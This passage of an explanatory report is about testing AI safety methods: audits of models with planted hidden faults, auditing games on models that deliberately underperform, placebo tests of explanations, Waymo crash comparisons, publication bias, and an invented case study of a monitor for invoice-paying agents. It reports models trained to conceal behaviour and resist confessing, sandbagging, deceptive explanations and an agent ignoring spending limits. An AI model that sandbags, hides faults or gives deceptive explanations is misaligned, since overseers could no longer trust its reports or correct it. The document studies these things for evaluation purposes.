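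A real success can mislead people if it is the only result they see. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without a sparse autoencoder and 8 of 16 with one. Across the whole set of models, autoencoders provided little benefit.

The scoring was generous, since the investigator got credit if any of its ten guesses was right. A company auditing a real model would not know which of ten guesses was right, and might spend weeks investigating nine faults that did not exist.

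Researchers can also test a method on artificial data for which they already know the right answers. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features and trained four designs of autoencoder on it. On the more realistic version of the data, all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, which would normally count as a good result. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

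The main doubt about this test is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. The training left traces so clear that an AI investigator could often work out a model's purpose from its internal activity on unrelated text. The paper calls these traces "artificially strong" compared with those that ordinary, more varied training would leave. A tool that does well on planted faults may therefore do worse on natural ones.

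Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules again with a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, one tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions also became better at recovering the rule. A poor result on the original models would have been partly due to the damage.

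In AuditBench, too, the investigator's success rate depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. It averaged 51 per cent when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22 per cent when they had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, and for those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

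How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on the share of faults the audit can find. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit never reports a fault that isn't there. If the audit finds 58 per cent of faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. If natural faults are as hard to find as the hardest planted ones, and the audit finds only 22 per cent of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 16 per cent.

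The investigators also must not know the answer in advance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately did badly on tests, several techniques showed promise only after the game ended and the researchers knew which models had done this. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

### Remove the safety content and see whether trust still rises

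AI researchers can test an explanation as medical researchers test a drug, by comparing it with a placebo. They can show some users the real explanation and others a version that sounds like a reason but gives no information, such as "The system chose this answer because its analysis supported it". If the empty version raises trust as much as the real one, the explanation's form produced the increase.

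Psychologists call this kind of content "placebic". Ellen Langer and two colleagues published a study of placebic information exchanged between people in 1978, and later researchers used placebic explanations to study trust in intelligent systems. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) describes a related property, fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model did. A low-fidelity explanation may contain plenty of information, none of it related to how the model reached its decision.

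Experiments that don't test empty explanations leave open whether people trust a system more because of what its explanations say or because it gives any at all. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system that recommends which settings to try next. Explanations raised their trust significantly whether they came as pictures, rules or ordinary language, with no significant difference between the three. People considered the system more reliable and competent, but their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was did not consistently improve. This would fit people responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. But the explanations were real, so their content may have raised trust.

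Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations were closer to an empty version, because they could not show how the model had reached its answer. Participants still usually found them helpful for understanding how it had done so.

Trust is not enough to measure, as these invented results show.

| What users see | Trust, out of 100 | Wrong answers they catch |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 20% |
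| Empty explanation | 62 | 20% |
| Real explanation | 64 | 35% |

Twelve of the 14 points of extra trust come from the explanation's form. A researcher who measured only trust would conclude that the real explanation was almost worthless, although it lets users catch many more errors. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to record how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. A message with no specific content can sometimes improve that too, as the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done.

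The test doesn't catch explanations that are persuasive but false, like those reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). A false explanation could easily earn more trust than an empty one, and a careless researcher would conclude that its content was useful. Adding a group that sees deliberately false explanations would expose the mistake.

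Trust may also have little room to rise. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which people tended to trust algorithms' recommendations without explanation. If nearly everyone already accepts the advice, a real explanation and an empty one will both appear to have no effect.

### Compare with real outcomes

Researchers don't need to understand how a system works to count what happens when people use it. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes such a count. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver and been involved in about 182 crashes with a reported injury. That is 0.67 per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

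The comparison requires several adjustments, any of which could bias the result. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal government, while the human figures come from police reports. Waymo raises the human rate because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. The conclusion doesn't depend on this correction, since without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes, and its cars were in about 3 of these, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

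Location matters more. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and it also varies within each city, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Crashes are generally more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because it lacks the data on when people drive.

The human figures also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because those people are on its roads. It overstates the benefit to a careful, sober driver who is thinking of taking one instead of driving. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says it is hard to make because nobody has good local figures for how far people drive sober.

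Waymo profits if the public believes these numbers, and it chose the method. But it publishes the data and identifies each crash in the government's records, so others can repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

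IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of this kind, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The human rate implies about 200 crashes, so the researchers would need to have missed some 136 Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Waymo's cars also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. The study was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

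A system with an excellent average safety record can still be dangerous in particular situations. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark that excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars behave there. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. Safety problems had now halted them in California twice that year.

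Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If so, they would not have affected the injury figures, which would include a car driving among road workers only if it hit one of them.

Researchers also cannot tell from the figures which safety work caused an improvement. If a company introduces new training for its cars in the same year as a better sensor, a fall in crashes might be due to either. To find out, the company would have to give the new training to only some of its cars and compare them with the rest.

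Comparing outcomes is unfair to basic research, such as work on how a network represents danger, because that research may take many years to affect a product. Researchers can still judge it by planting known answers or randomising the model, since neither requires a finished product.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem, because there may be no outcomes to count until it is too late. If a system runs for 1,000 days without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 days, or roughly one a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

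### Ask whether a bad result was possible and would have been published

A good result is weak evidence of safety if a bad one could not have happened or would not have been published. Suppose safe systems pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and unsafe ones pass 30 per cent of the time. If a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a pass raises the chance that it is safe to 75 per cent. But if the company can take the test up to three times and publish only a pass, and the attempts are independent, almost all safe systems will end up with a published pass, and so will 66 per cent of unsafe ones. A published pass then raises the chance that the system is safe to only 60 per cent.

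AuditBench reported that transcripts from Petri, an Anthropic tool, left the investigator slightly worse off than ordinary chat did, although several of the people who wrote the paper work at Anthropic or had helped to build Petri. The paper explained that Petri's standard scenarios were too narrow and that the investigator relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself. Publishing this bad result makes the good results in the same paper more credible.

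The rest of the driverless car industry looks worse by this standard. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government, but IIHS points out that they need not report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. A company with a poor record has good reason to withhold its mileage, so Waymo's figures are not evidence about driverless cars in general.

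The most useful sign for outsiders is a definition of failure that the researchers wrote down before they had results. It also matters who could have stopped publication, as Anthropic could have with METR's review of its risk report. A team's past work helps too, since researchers who have published several disappointing results have shown they are willing to.

Good work can fail this test. An engineer who fixes a known bug expects the fix to work, and it usually does, but the fix is still valuable. Some results should stay secret, such as the exact wording that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen. Work that only reassures can also pass, because a company might disclose small failures to make its larger claims more believable, or publish everything about an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

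### A worked assessment

Suppose a software firm sells a monitor for AI agents that pay a company's invoices. The monitor shows a green or red light beside the agent's work, with a short paragraph explaining why. The firm says the monitor "makes AI agents safe". An outside team runs all five tests on it and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

| Test | What the team found | Verdict |
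|---|---|---|
| Change the system | With an agent trained to ignore spending limits, the light was red for 70 per cent of invoices instead of 4 per cent. The paragraph hardly changed. | The light passes and the paragraph fails |
| Plant known faults | The monitor found 34 of 40 sudden faults, but 1 of 10 that developed over several weeks. | Passes for sudden faults only |
| Remove the content | Staff trusted the agent just as much, and caught just as many errors, when stock phrases replaced the paragraph. | The paragraph fails |
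| Compare outcomes | In 20 offices chosen by lottery to use the monitor, agents made 20 wrong payments in six months. In 20 similar offices without it, they made 44. Neither group had a large fraud. | Passes for ordinary errors |
| Possible bad result | The team defined failure in advance, but the firm could have blocked publication. | Passes in part |

The light is worth having because it responds to the agent's behaviour, and the offices that used it made fewer than half as many wrong payments, a difference too large to be likely by chance. The paragraph only reassures people, so the firm could delete it without making anyone less safe, and might then have time to work on the slow faults.

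The claim that the monitor makes agents safe goes well beyond the evidence. The monitor nearly always missed faults that grew over several weeks, as a slow fraud would, and six months without a large fraud in either group is almost no evidence of how often one would occur. A finance director could reasonably buy the monitor to catch everyday mistakes and still have an accountant check the books each month. Since the firm could have suppressed a bad result, she should also ask whether it has commissioned any other trials.
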